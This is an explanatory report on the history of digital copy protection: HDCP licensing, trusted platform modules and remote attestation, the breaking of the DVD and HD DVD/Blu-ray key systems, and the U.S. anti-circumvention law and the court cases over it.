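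A manufacturer that left out HDCP would lose a great deal, because the contracts do not depend on the secrecy of the keys. A Blu-ray player without HDCP on its output would break the disc licence whether or not the protection works. A television without HDCP would show no picture from a player that complies with the licence. Under the licence for HDCP version 2, licensees must follow the rules even if products for getting round HDCP exist. Studios seem to have accepted that such products exist. Under television contracts collected in Law Insider's *Common use of Digital Outputs Clause in Contracts*, a service need not even notify the studio when third parties hack HDCP.

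The contracts do not bind a company that never signed one, such as the seller of a converter that turns HDCP video into an unprotected signal. Intel and the studios rely on the courts to stop these sellers. Waldrop told Cablefax that technical measures would never solve everything and that "enforcement is a big part of our strategy". The threat of a lawsuit probably keeps converters out of large American shops, but it does less to deter small sellers abroad. One of Schneier's readers, writing from outside the United States, claimed to own a $25 HDMI switch that removed the protection, though another reader doubted that such cheap devices were on sale.

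The contracts seem the most important of these explanations. Low cost makes it easy for manufacturers to comply but gives them no reason to. Lawsuits against converter sellers matter mainly because they stop an unlicensed product from becoming a normal purchase. A leaked key does not weaken the contracts as long as buyers expect any player to work with any television. The reader who told Felten in 2006 that weak encryption would be enough had a point about controlling manufacturers. But weak encryption is not enough to stop copying, since one person with an unlicensed converter can put a film online.

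### Buyers of the first high-definition sets

HDCP hurt early buyers of high-definition screens most. Many of their sets had only analogue inputs for high definition, or a DVI socket without HDCP. One of Felten's readers had bought a 24-inch monitor whose specifications were ideal for high-definition television, but when connected to a cable box, it displayed only the message "encryption not supported".

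Blu-ray could have made this worse. A disc could carry a flag that caused the player to reduce the resolution of its analogue output, typically to 960 by 540 pixels, a quarter of full high definition. Owners of expensive early sets would then have seen a picture not much better than a DVD's.

A simple adapter would have solved the problem, but the licence's output rules barred licensed companies from selling one. People who lawfully owned their discs and screens were therefore among the most likely customers for unlicensed converters. Another of Schneier's readers hoped the 2010 leak would lead to a cheap converter for connecting a Blu-ray player to a large monitor that could show the full picture but lacked HDCP.

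In 2006 readers of Felten's blog reported that most studios had promised not to use the resolution flag for the time being, and that Sony's first players would send a high-definition picture to older sets. The licence then phased out the analogue connection. Dixon gave December 2011 as the date for removing high-definition analogue video from new players, and December 2013 for removing analogue video altogether. An owner could keep using an old player, but if it broke, a new one would not work with the old set.

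Some buyers had the same problem again with 4K. Ultra HD Blu-ray discs and the main streaming services generally require HDCP 2.2 or later for a 4K picture, but many of the first 4K televisions supported only version 1. Those televisions could display 4K, but an external player would send them ordinary high definition at most. An older amplifier between the player and the screen can have the same effect, even when the player and television are both new.

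## Trusted platform modules and control of the personal computer

HDCP lets a player check the screen it is connected to. A personal computer is harder to check because it can hold the right keys and still run a program that its owner has altered to save the film. A trusted platform module (TPM) can help. This security chip stores keys, records which software the computer started, and can send an outside party a signed statement of that record, called an attestation.

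Documents from the time only partly support the common belief that Hollywood got the trusted platform module into PCs. The studios ended up protecting their films with other hardware.

### What the chip does

A TPM cannot stop a program from running; the computer's own software has to do that. The chip only receives data and sends back replies, as Safford (2002) explained in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*. Safford worked at IBM and had checked this on a computer with the chip, under both Windows and Linux.

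Measurement comes first. When the computer starts, each program calculates a hash of the next one before handing over to it. A hash is a fixed-length number computed from the program's code, and changing a single character of the code gives a completely different number. The TPM keeps the results in registers that software cannot simply overwrite. It can only add to them:

new value = hash of (old value followed by new measurement).

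The final value therefore depends on every program in the chain and on their order. An altered program runs only after its hash has gone into the register. Hiding the change would require further measurements that bring the register back to the expected value, and nobody knows a practical way to find these if the hash function is sound. The weak point is the first piece of firmware, which nothing else measures.

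The second function, sealing, ties a secret to those values. The TPM encrypts the secret, such as the key to a set of files, and decrypts it only when the registers hold the values that the owner or a program specified. If a virus has changed the operating system, or somebody has started the computer from another disk, the values differ and the secret stays encrypted. Another computer can't decrypt a copy of the secret either, because the decryption key never leaves the original chip.

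For attestation, the TPM signs the register values with a key of its own. The outside party needs evidence that this key belongs to a real TPM rather than to a program imitating one, so each chip has a unique endorsement key. But showing the endorsement key to every website would let companies track the computer. Network Computing's *Trusted Computing* describes the original solution, in which a trusted third party checks the endorsement key and certifies a separate key for signing. That third party could still identify the computer. After the European Union objected, the designers added a way for a chip to prove that it belongs to a group of genuine TPMs without revealing which one it is.

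### Refusing a modified film player

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge and the best-known critic of the technology, used Disney as an example. In Anderson (2003), in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, a computer has to prove that it is a suitable recipient of *Snow White* before Disney's server will send the film. With a TPM, the exchange could go like this:

1. The computer starts, and the TPM's registers accumulate the measurements of the firmware, the operating system and the film player.
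2. The player requests the film, and the service replies with a random number.
3. The TPM signs the register values together with that number.
4. The service checks the signature and compares the values with its list of approved software.
5. If they match, the service sends the encrypted film, along with a key that the TPM will release only while the registers hold the approved values.

Suppose the owner changes the player so that it saves an unscrambled copy. The player's hash changes, so the values no longer match the list and the service sends nothing. Editing the values would invalidate the signature. Replaying yesterday's attestation fails because it contains yesterday's random number. The owner could get the key with the approved player and then restart with the altered one, but the registers would hold different values, so the key would stay sealed.

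Keeping up with the values would have been tedious for the service, though, because every driver or firmware update can change them and PCs come in a vast number of combinations. An attestation also identifies software without showing that it is secure, so an approved player with a flaw that lets people copy films would still produce an accurate attestation.

### Did Hollywood ask for it?

On 11 October 1999, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft announced the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (1999). Their press release was about business on the internet and did not mention films or copying. They cited a forecast that online trade between businesses would grow from $43 billion in 1998 to $1.3 trillion in 2003, and said businesses lacked a standard way to secure their PCs. They promised that owners would keep "complete control" over the information in their machines.

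The press release's omission of copy protection proves little, because companies would hardly have advertised it. The chip itself is better evidence. IBM was already selling a predecessor in its desktops and ThinkPad laptops. According to Safford, it was basically a smart card fixed to the main board, which saved customers from buying separate cards and readers. The designers of the alliance's chip did not try to stop owners from physically attacking it, which is the first protection a film company would have wanted. IBM had also never recorded the endorsement keys of the chips it sold, because no customer had asked it to, so nobody could have certified those chips to a film service. Safford was defending IBM's product, but other people could check his claims about the hardware.

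Microsoft's plan, code-named Palladium, did have a connection to Hollywood. *The Big Secret* (Levy, 2002), a Newsweek article that revealed the project, traced it to 1997 and to Peter Biddle, Microsoft's liaison to the makers of DVD drives. Biddle also represented Microsoft at the Copy Protection Technical Working Group, according to *Palladium summary?* (Schoen, 2002), a set of notes on a briefing at the company. John Manferdelli, who ran the project, said in an interview published by Microsoft (2002) that it grew out of attempts to protect online movies. The engineers then realised that protecting a film on a customer's computer is the same problem as protecting a medical record on somebody else's computer, because the person who cares about the data doesn't control the machine.

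Microsoft tried to distinguish Palladium from digital rights management (DRM), technology that enforces rules on how files are used. Manferdelli said that neither required the other, although Palladium would give DRM systems a safer place to keep their keys. But Microsoft was offering Palladium to studios and record labels at the time. The Register also noticed that the white paper distinguishing Palladium from DRM came from Microsoft's Content Security Business Unit (Lettice, in *MS white paper says Palladium open, clean, not DRM*).

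Palladium was a separate project from the TPM. It needed a security chip and changes to the processor, memory controller, and graphics and keyboard connections. Biddle (2002) said in *dangers of TCPA/palladium* that the TPM of the time was incompatible with Palladium and lacked functions it needed. The two projects were converging by late 2003, which helps explain why people confused them.

Anderson thought that DRM was the original motive for the whole effort, including Intel's part in it. He said Intel wanted the PC to be the centre of home entertainment and feared that other devices would displace it if it couldn't protect films. Schoen's notes attribute a similar fear to Microsoft, which expected to lose out to consumer electronics platforms that offered publishers DRM. Both accounts are plausible, and they would mean that the studios influenced the design much as they had with DVD, through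 their power to withhold films. Anderson called the TPM the "Fritz chip" after Senator Hollings, but the Hollings bill never named a technology. The popular belief is therefore about half right for Palladium and mostly wrong for the TPM, which computer companies designed to sell to other companies.

The alliance also had trouble getting anything done. Tom's Hardware's *Staying In Control With Trusted Platform Modules* says that any of the alliance's 200 members could block a decision. In April 2003 a smaller core of companies set up a successor, the Trusted Computing Group, in which only a few members had the right to decide. Tech Monitor reported that month that IBM was still the only company selling products that met the alliance's specifications, more than two years after they were published.

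### Whose orders the computer follows

Richard Stallman, founder of the free software movement, warned in *Can you trust your computer?* (2002) that media and computer companies were planning to make computers obey the companies instead of the people who owned them.

Anderson worried more about competition. A law firm in 2003 could switch from Microsoft Office to a rival by installing the new software, training its staff and converting its files. If a thousand clients had sent it documents that only Microsoft's software could open, it might need permission from each client before converting them. Most firms wouldn't bother, so Microsoft could raise its prices. Anderson also expected courts and governments to order the deletion of documents they disliked, first for reasons few people would object to and later for political ones.

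The designers replied that the technology was optional and protected the owner. Safford pointed out that owners could disable the TPM in the computer's settings and could unplug IBM's version. Biddle said that a Palladium PC would still do everything an ordinary PC could, including running any operating system. Some of their complaints about the critics were legitimate. An earlier version of Anderson's FAQ had described lists of approved hardware and revoked serial numbers as part of the TPM, but Safford found neither feature in the specifications or in any product.

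But an off switch doesn't settle the matter if people can't practically use it, which was Anderson's best argument. The chip would not release the keys to sealed files while it was off, and a bank could refuse to deal with a customer who declined to attest. He compared this with people using Microsoft Word because everyone they knew sent them Word documents, and predicted that by 2008 the drawbacks of switching off might be "simply intolerable". His argument depends on services demanding attestations, which the designers could not promise to prevent.

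The Trusted Computing Group published principles stating that nobody should coerce people into using the chip. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2005) praised the document but noted that the group could not enforce it. The group owned no patents on the technology, so it had no licence in which to set conditions. Anderson had argued that it should have organised itself differently for this reason. A licence like the one for DVD might have bound software companies to respect the computer's owner. The commentary doubted that the members would ever have agreed to pool their patents.

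### Owner override

Seth Schoen, a technologist at EFF, proposed changing the chip. In *Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003), he supported most of the technology, including sealed storage, and objected mainly to attestation that the owner could not falsify. Such attestation would end some harmless lying that people were used to. For example, if a bank's website insisted on Internet Explorer, people using another browser could set it to identify itself as Internet Explorer.

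Under his proposal, called owner override, the owner could tell the TPM to sign register values the owner chose instead of the real ones. The owner would have to be physically at the machine, so a virus could not do it remotely. A bank could still detect changes that the customer didn't know about. A company that owned its employees' computers would keep the override for itself and could still check what they ran.

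In the *Snow White* example, the owner of the altered player would select the approved values, the TPM would sign them, and Disney would send the film. Owner override therefore rules out every use of attestation that is meant to guard against the owner. Schoen acknowledged that attestation could then no longer stop cheating in online games, or stop volunteers from faking results in projects that split a large calculation among home computers. He found this acceptable because PCs had never been able to do those things anyway. In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, he wrote that the companies in the Trusted Computing Group resisted the idea. A government checking on the owners of AI chips would have to reject it too.

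An earlier commentary from Stanford CIS (2003) compared owner override with a legal ban on using attestation against competitors. A ban would keep attestations truthful, so games and film services could still rely on them. But it would not protect owners immediately, as an override would, because someone would have to prove misuse, and a company can easily present an anti-competitive rule as a security measure. Anderson expected any European case against Microsoft to end too late to matter. The commentary did not choose between the two, but suggested that lawyers would probably prefer the ban and technologists the override.

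The designers' version of attestation preserved the most uses for it, but owners could only report truthfully what software their computers were running or refuse to report it. Neither alternative to this version became part of the standard.

### How TPMs reached most PCs

Businesses bought TPMs first, as IBM had expected. Disk encryption was the use that mattered most to them. Microsoft never released Palladium in the form it had announced, but in 2007 the business and top-end editions of Windows Vista included BitLocker, which encrypts the computer's disk and can seal the key to the TPM's measurements. A thief who removes the disk, or starts the laptop from another one, cannot get the key from the chip. The owner wants this protection to work, so the TPM's weak defences against its owner hardly matter. Also in 2007, the US Defense Department began requiring TPMs in its new computers.

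Intel and AMD later built the same functions into their processors, as Anderson had predicted, so PC makers no longer needed a separate chip. In 2016, Microsoft began requiring most new Windows 10 PCs to have TPM 2.0, the current version of the standard. Windows 11, released in 2021, required it even on computers that people already owned. According to Hackaday's *Forced E-Waste PCs and the Case of Windows 11's Trusted Platform* (2025), TPMs had seen little use until then outside certain business and government applications. Owners can bypass the requirement, but Microsoft does not support this.

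That was effectively a mandate, though no legislature or studio had a part in it. PC makers needed Windows much as makers of DVD players had needed films, so Microsoft could set the terms. The requirement also pushed the cost onto existing PC owners. Lansweeper, which tracks business computers, found that over 40% of the 30 million it managed could not run Windows 11, according to the Free Software Foundation, as reported in Slashdot's *FSF Reminds Consumers That Truly Free OS's Exist*. The TPM requirement was only one reason, because Windows 11 also excludes many older processors.

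The Trusted Computing Group has counted more than a billion devices that use its technologies, but that figure doesn't measure how many owners have ever sent an attestation.

### Films moved to other hardware

In a campaign against the Windows 11 requirement, the Free Software Foundation claimed that most major streaming services used the TPM to decrypt video. Matthew Garrett, a Linux security developer, rejected this claim in *The GPU, not the TPM, is the root of hardware DRM* (2025). TPMs are far too slow to decrypt a film. When a service requires hardware protection on a PC, the graphics chip decrypts the video in memory that ordinary programs cannot read, then sends it to the screen under HDCP. Phones use a protected area of the main processor in a similar way.

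This suits the studios better than the TPM would have. The service doesn't need to check the whole operating system, because the unscrambled film never passes through it. The owner can alter any ordinary program on the computer without gaining access to the film. Techrights (2025) reports that Stallman considered the TPMs of 2015 harmless because the industry had failed to use them for DRM, but that he sees TPM 2.0 as the danger he had warned about.

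Official playback of 4K Blu-ray discs on a PC required Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), along with a suitable Intel graphics chip. SGX, introduced in 2015, let a program run in a region of memory that even the operating system could not read, and attest to a remote server that it was doing so. This was close to what Microsoft had promised with Palladium. Intel then dropped SGX from its consumer processors, starting with the eleventh generation, released in 2020 and 2021. CyberLink, whose PowerDVD was the main licensed player, told customers who wanted to watch 4K discs to keep their older processors.

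Someone who bought a newer and faster computer could therefore no longer play 4K discs they owned, at least with licensed software. Intel kept SGX in its server processors, where cloud customers had a use for it. By then researchers had repeatedly extracted secrets from SGX, which may have made it less attractive, and few people watched 4K discs on a PC. Although the studios required SGX for playing the discs on a PC, they could not make Intel keep it in consumer processors. They had no licence with Intel's processor business comparable to the DVD licence, and the discs still worked in stand-alone players.

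### Games and phones

Game companies eventually adopted attestation on PCs to prevent cheating, a use that Schoen had been willing to sacrifice. Riot Games has required TPM 2.0 for its shooter *Valorant* on Windows 11 since 2021. *Battlefield 6* and *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7*, from two of the biggest game series, introduced TPM requirements in the autumn of 2025.

A company can require a TPM without demanding an attestation, and the companies reveal little about their checks. In *Yes for DRM*, excors (2025), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, gave an account of how *Valorant* uses the chip. Some cheating programs run underneath Windows and imitate a TPM, and attestation exposes the imitation. Riot mainly wants an identity for the machine that is hard to fake, so that a banned player can't simply open a new free account. By this account, a determined cheat can still plug in a separate TPM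 and replace it after each ban, but having to buy a new one each time may be enough of a deterrent for a game.

These rules partly bear out the critics. An outside company decides which settings a computer must have, and a player who refuses cannot play. Linux users cannot officially play these games on Linux at all, although that is mostly because the anti-cheat software works only on Windows. But the critics expected this about twenty years too early, and they missed a reason players might accept such checks, which is that honest players benefit when the company checks everyone else's computer. People who rent films gain nothing from checks on other viewers. Game companies also waited until Windows 11 had put TPMs in a large share of their customers' machines, whereas a film service that required attestation in 2003 would have turned away almost everyone.

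The forecast fits phones better. Google's Play Integrity service lets an Android app check whether the phone is running software that Google has certified, and the check can rely on an attestation from the phone's protected hardware. Some banking apps will not run on phones that fail the check, even if the owner installed a different operating system and considers it more secure. In 2023 Google engineers proposed a similar check for websites, which could have produced the locked-out browsers that Schoen described. Rival browser makers objected, and Google dropped the proposal that November.

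## Broken keys, replacement keys and the law against circumvention

A film player has to contain the keys it uses, so its owner can always try to extract them. In 1999 programmers extracted a key from a DVD player. In 2007 others did the same with players for HD DVD and Blu-ray, the two rival formats that followed. The industry issued replacement keys and filed lawsuits under the anti-circumvention statute of 1998.

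### How a DVD player unlocks a disc

CSS, the DVD scrambling system, has three layers of keys. Each disc carries about 400 locked copies of its disc key, and each copy opens with a different player key, the DVD system's name for a device key. A player opens its own copy of the disc key and uses it to open the title key, which the disc also carries only in locked form. The title key unscrambles the film.

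The layers let competing manufacturers' machines play the same disc without sharing a key. They also gave the licensor a possible remedy if a player's key leaked, which was to leave that player's copy of the disc key off all future discs.

CSS keys are only 40 bits long, according to NIU's *Content Scrambling System (CSS)*, a university lecture slide. That length allows 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, keys. American export rules of the mid-1990s permitted little more than 40 bits in mass-market products. A computer that tests a million keys a second can try them all in about 13 days. With 56 bits, the same search would take about 2,300 years.

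### The break of 1999

In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two other people reverse-engineered a licensed player and found the CSS algorithm and keys, according to The IT Law Wiki. The player was XingDVD, a Windows program from Xing, a subsidiary of RealNetworks. Xing had left its key poorly protected, despite the licence's robustness rules. In October Johansen posted DeCSS, a small program that saved the film on a DVD as an unscrambled file.

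Johansen said the aim of DeCSS was to play DVDs on Linux, which had no licensed player. The studios doubted this because DeCSS ran on Windows. Johansen said it did so because Linux could not yet read the file system used on DVDs.

Once the algorithm was public, other people could examine the cipher. Within weeks, Stevenson (1999) concluded in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* that the films would have been unprotected even if every manufacturer had kept its keys safe in hardware, because the cipher was so weak that an attacker did not need a player key. At the weakest point, an attacker had to test only about 33 million possibilities (2^25) instead of 1.1 trillion, and a home computer of the time could do that in under a minute.

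The licensor could still have left Xing's copy of the disc key off new discs, but that would not have repaired the system. Discs already sold would still carry the copy. People also used one player key to work out others, and soon had more than 170. After Stevenson's analysis, they could decrypt discs without any player key. Only a stronger cipher would have helped, but existing DVD players could not have read discs that used one, so the studios had to wait for a new format.

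### Shutting out one player in eight

A group of electronics, computer and film companies designed the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which both HD DVD and Blu-ray used. AACS replaced the weak cipher with AES, a public standard, and used 128-bit keys. It could also exclude a compromised player much more precisely.

CSS had only a few hundred player keys, so every copy of a product shared one. AACS could give each stand-alone player its own keys. But storing a separately encrypted copy of a disc's secret for each of a billion players, at 16 bytes per copy, would fill about two-thirds of a single-layer Blu-ray disc, so the designers arranged the keys in a tree.

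A simplified tree with eight players shows the idea. Each player has a key of its own. It also shares one key with its neighbour, another with its group of four, and a last one with all eight. Player 3, for example, holds four keys:

- its own key;
- the key for players 3 and 4;
- the key for players 1 to 4;
- the key for players 1 to 8.

As long as no keys have leaked, a disc needs only one locked copy of its secret, which opens with the key that all eight players share. Now suppose someone publishes all four of player 3's keys. New discs must avoid those four, so the licensor locks the secret three times with other keys:

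| Key used on new discs | Players that can open it |
|---|---|
| Key for players 1 and 2 | 1, 2 |
| Player 4's own key | 4 |
| Key for players 5 to 8 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |

Each of the seven other players holds exactly one of these keys, and player 3 holds none. If player 6's keys leak later, the licensor replaces the key for players 5 to 8 with player 5's own key and the key for players 7 and 8. There are then four locked copies, and the remaining six players work as before.

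The method scales well because doubling the number of players adds only one step. With about a billion players (2^30), each holds 31 keys, and excluding one takes 30 locked copies, or 480 bytes. AACS uses a more efficient version of the same idea. The locked copies are stored on each disc in a file called the media key block. According to AACS documentation quoted by CDRinfo, an excluded device that reads a new block calculates a different key from the one all other products calculate.

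This precision helps only if the licensor knows which player the leaked key came from. The licensor can trace player 3's own key to player 3, but the key that all eight players share could have come from any of them.

### The leaks of 2007

Attackers began with the keys to individual films. Around the end of 2006, someone called Muslix64 released a program that could decrypt an HD DVD if the user had that disc's key. More than 100 of these keys, for films such as *King Kong*, were soon circulating, according to TV Technology's *HD optical formats hacked again*. Princeton CITP pointed out that the method was cumbersome because somebody with the right skills had to get hold of each new disc, extract its key and post it.

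In February 2007 someone called Arnezami found a processing key, which players use at an intermediate step, by examining a computer's memory while it played a film. The key worked on every disc then on sale because of how the licensor had selected these keys. It was like the key that all eight players share in the example, so the licensor couldn't tell from it which player to exclude. The licensor tried to shut down websites that published the key, as Freedom to Tinker reported, and users reposted it widely.

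About two weeks later, the first device keys from an identifiable player appeared, those of WinDVD, a program for playing discs on a PC. The licensing body announced that it was deactivating them. Fox News reported that its chairman, Michael Ayers, said WinDVD's maker had updated the program and was blocking access to its inner workings. According to CDRinfo, information about getting round the updated version soon appeared on a hackers' forum, along with a method that used an HD DVD drive made for the Xbox 360.

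The discs that excluded the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May 2007, about three months after the keys appeared. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) attributed much of the delay to the licence, which gave manufacturers 90 days' notice to update their products. People who got the new discs early confirmed that the old keys did not work on them.

The first key replacement failed before the new discs officially went on sale. On 17 May, five days before the release date, SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold software for defeating copy protection, updated its AnyDVD program to copy them. It had apparently extracted a key from a different player some time earlier and kept it secret until the licensing body had excluded all the known ones. By the end of May, someone had also published the new discs' processing key.

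SlySoft's tactic showed that no key tree can stop attackers from collecting keys from several players and using them one at a time. If they break a new player every 60 days, and the licensor needs 90 days to exclude one, they will always have a key that works. A shorter notice period would have helped, but Princeton CITP estimated that pressing and shipping discs would still take at least several weeks.

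Even instant exclusion would only have bought time. Princeton CITP's *AACS* set out a model in which attackers break a new player every *C* days on average, at random moments, and the value of protecting a disc falls off exponentially after its release. The rate of that fall is set by a number of days, *L*, and about 63% of the value comes in the first *L* days. Suppose the licensor excludes every leaked player at once. A new disc is then safe only until the next break, because the next broken player can open it. If the wait is *T* days, the studio has by then had 1 − e^(−T/L) of the value. Averaged over all possible waits, this comes to

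share of value protected = *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*).

With *L* equal to 90, the studio would keep two-thirds of the value of protection if a break came every 180 days, and a quarter if one came every 30 days. The results depend much more on how hard the players are to break than on how elegantly the licensor can exclude them.

Some Blu-ray discs had a second defence called BD+, a small program on the disc that runs inside the player and checks for signs of tampering. In July 2007 an industry analyst predicted that BD+ would probably last ten years. SlySoft announced in March 2008 that AnyDVD could copy those discs too.

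### What section 1201 bans

Replacement keys protected films only briefly, if at all, so the studios relied heavily on the anti-circumvention statute, section 1201 of the U.S. copyright code. The statute contains two main bans, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12* gives its full text.

The ban on the act of circumvention applies only to a measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, such as a disc's encryption. Circumventing includes descrambling, decrypting, bypassing or disabling the measure without the copyright owner's authority. Congress delayed this ban for two years, until 28 October 2000. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* explains that getting round a control that only restricts copying is not itself illegal, although what the person does next may infringe copyright.

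The ban on tools covers both kinds of control and took effect immediately. Nobody may make, import, sell or give away a product or service that meets any one of three tests:

1. Its maker designed or produced it primarily for circumvention.
2. It has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from circumvention.
3. Its seller markets it for circumvention, or knowingly works with someone who does.

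These tests are stricter than the Betamax rule, which protects any copying equipment capable of substantial lawful use. A program that copies DVDs might be used entirely for lawful backups and still fail the first test.

A measure can be "effective" under the statute without being strong. It only has to require, in normal operation, a key or process that the copyright owner has authorised, so the weak CSS cipher qualified. But in 2007 a Helsinki court, applying similar wording in Finnish law, held that CSS was no longer effective because anyone could find software to break it. An appeals court reversed that decision the following year.

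The law doesn't impose a general duty on manufacturers to make their products respond to protection measures, but this exemption covers only products that don't otherwise violate the bans on circumvention tools. A manufacturer may therefore ignore a copy-control flag but may not decrypt a film without permission.

An early case tested the difference. RealNetworks' streaming system had an authentication step and a flag that showed whether users could save a file. Streambox sold a program that imitated the authentication and ignored the flag. Streambox argued that the clause allowed it to ignore flags. In January 2000 a federal court in Seattle found that the clause did not help Streambox, because the program also bypassed the authentication.

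### Three lawsuits over DeCSS

The studios used the ban on tools against Eric Corley, whose hacker magazine *2600* had posted DeCSS on its website. Kaplan (2000), in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, ruled that posting the program was illegal and barred Corley from linking to other sites that offered it. Corley argued that computer code is speech, which the First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution protects.

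The Second Circuit appeals court upheld the ban in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001). It agreed that code can be protected speech, but held that Congress may prohibit posting code that gives unauthorised access to copyrighted works, because the prohibition does not depend on what the code expresses. The judges also rejected the argument that the law destroyed fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying for purposes such as criticism and teaching. They reasoned that a critic could still film the screen, and that fair use did not guarantee a copy in the best quality or by the most convenient method.

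The DVD CCA, which licenses CSS, tried trade secret law instead. In December 1999 it sued Andrew Bunner and many others in California for reposting DeCSS, and won a preliminary injunction the next month. The California Supreme Court held in 2003 that such an order could be compatible with free speech if CSS was still a trade secret, and sent the case back. In February 2004 an appeals court found that CSS probably had not been secret even when the judge issued the injunction, because so many people had already copied it. The DVD CCA had added to the problem by filing the CSS code in the public court record and only later asking the judge to seal it.

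Trade secret law is a poor remedy for a leaked key because the protection disappears as the leak spreads. Under Section 1201, however, distributing a key or program can be illegal even if it is already completely public.

Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen in 2002 under a law against breaking into other people's data. Norway had no ban on circumvention until 2005. An Oslo court acquitted him in January 2003, and an appeals court did the same that December. The courts reasoned that he had bought the DVDs and was entitled to watch them, and that prosecutors had not shown that the program had been used to make illegal copies.

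### What disappeared from shops

American courts ruled against companies that openly sold DVD copying programs. 321 Studios sold a popular one, DVD X Copy, in ordinary shops. A federal court ordered the company to stop selling it in February 2004, and the company closed that August.

RealNetworks had a better case. It held a CSS licence, and its RealDVD program kept the copies encrypted and let them play only on a few registered computers. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel barred sales in August 2009, holding that the licence allowed RealNetworks to play discs but not to copy them. She accepted that an owner's backup copy might be fair use, but held that selling the tool to make it was still illegal. The statute had thus been used against a company that tried to prevent piracy. RealNetworks' own subsidiary had released the player that exposed CSS ten years earlier.

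Prosecutors have also used the ban on tools, for example against a man who sold counterfeit access cards for satellite television and another who sold chips that let game consoles run pirated games (Pillard, 2024, *Green v. United States Department of Justice*).

Free software from abroad was much harder to stop. VideoLAN, a French non-profit, still distributes a library that lets its VLC player and other programs play encrypted DVDs without a licence. Most American distributors of Linux leave the library out of their standard package, but users can add it in a few minutes. SlySoft kept selling AnyDVD from Antigua for years. A court there convicted its owner in 2014, and the company closed in February 2016, but its developers soon relaunched the program under another name.

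The statute kept a convenient, well-advertised DVD copier off the shelves of large American retailers. It also discouraged established companies from making one and investors from funding one. That probably stopped many casual users from copying discs, but the statute could not keep films off file-sharing networks, which needed only one copy of each film.

### Researchers and the threat of lawsuits

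The law also affected people who studied protection systems. In September 2000 SDMI, the music industry's failed standards group, invited the public to try to remove its proposed watermarks from sample recordings. It offered up to $10,000 to anyone who succeeded and kept the method confidential. Edward Felten's team, from Princeton, Rice University and a Xerox laboratory, reported that it had defeated all four watermarks. The team gave up the prize so that it could publish.

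In April 2001 a lawyer at the record companies' trade association wrote to Felten on SDMI's behalf, warning that publishing the paper could break the terms of the challenge and expose the researchers to legal action under the 1998 statute. The researchers withdrew the paper from a conference in Pittsburgh. The association then said it had never intended to sue. With help from EFF, Felten's team asked a federal court to confirm its right to publish, and it presented the paper in August. The judge dismissed the case on 28 November 2001, the same day as the *Corley* decision, because the industry had withdrawn its threat and there was no longer a dispute to settle.

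Felten published after a four-month delay. But other researchers could not count on the publicity and free legal help he received. That July, the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, after he gave a talk at a conference in Las Vegas. Sklyarov had helped write a program, legal in Russia, that removed restrictions from electronic books. Prosecutors later dropped the charges in return for his testimony, and a jury acquitted his employer in December 2002.

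In August 2001 the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had found a serious flaw in HDCP but would not publish the details for fear of being sued or arrested in the United States. Crosby and colleagues published an attack on HDCP's master key that same year, so his silence did not protect the system, but it left manufacturers with one fewer independent analysis when deciding whether to adopt HDCP.

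Congress had tried to protect research with two permanent exceptions. One allows people to break encryption on a lawfully obtained copy if good-faith research requires it and they first make a good-faith effort to get permission. Courts must also consider whether the researcher is suitably trained or employed, and whether publication helped the field or helped infringers. The other exception covers security testing but requires authorisation from the owner or operator of the computer. A researcher who buys a device can authorise tests on it, but may need permission to test a system that others run.

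Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, considered these exceptions too narrow and vague. Green had found flaws in car anti-theft systems and Apple's iMessage. He said fear of liability had kept him from investigating some devices and discouraged him from telling others about vulnerabilities. In 2016 he and Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware designer, challenged section 1201 in court, represented by EFF.

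### The courts uphold the bans

Huang wanted to sell a device called NeTVCR that would bypass HDCP so that people could save and edit high-definition video. One proposed use was to show a live presidential debate and a commentator's blog on the same screen. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block enforcement of the law against him. The judges expected such a device to "eviscerate virtually every single video content delivery protection system". HDCP's master key had been public for twelve years by then, so the encryption could no longer prevent such devices from working, but the law still banned selling them.

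Green and Huang then asked the court to strike down the bans entirely. Judge Pillard rejected the request in August 2024, comparing circumvention to trespassing. A law against trespass may stop a protester from reaching the best place to demonstrate, but it isn't a law about speech. Much of what the statute prohibits, such as breaking into a music service to listen for free, has little to do with expression. The plaintiffs had not shown that the statute's unconstitutional uses outweighed its lawful ones.

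The decision still allows narrower challenges, such as a claim that the law burdens a particular speaker too heavily or that the government granted an exemption because it favored one viewpoint over another.

Appeals courts also still disagree about whether circumvention is illegal when it has no reasonable connection to copyright infringement. Chamberlain, which made garage door openers, sued a company under section 1201 for selling a compatible remote control. In 2004 the federal appeals court that handles patent cases ruled that circumvention is illegal only if it has such a connection. The appeals court for the western states later rejected that reading. Pillard noted the disagreement but took no side, because neither party had raised the point. Under the western court's reading, a manufacturer can put a lock on any product that contains software and invoke copyright law against people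 who bypass the lock.

### Exemptions every three years

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban on the act of circumvention, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Applicants must show that the ban is likely to harm lawful uses over the next three years. An exemption covers everyone who makes the exempted use, but it expires after three years unless someone asks to renew it.

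These exemptions never lift the ban on tools. A film student may be allowed to decrypt a DVD for a class, but nobody may sell the student a program that does it. People with technical skills can write their own, and everyone else has to rely on the foreign and free programs that the studios failed to suppress.

Green got a suitable exemption for security research in 2018 and dropped that part of his lawsuit. The Librarian of Congress renewed the exemption without opposition in October 2024. Its supporters cited research on voting machines, financial devices and smartphones. The Librarian also added exemptions for repairing food preparation equipment in shops and restaurants, and for vehicle owners who want the data their vehicles record.

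An exemption that let people with physical disabilities use alternative video game controllers lapsed in 2024. Nobody had objected to it, and the Copyright Office thought the case so strong that it recommended a permanent exemption to Congress. But no one filed a renewal petition, so the Register could not recommend keeping it.

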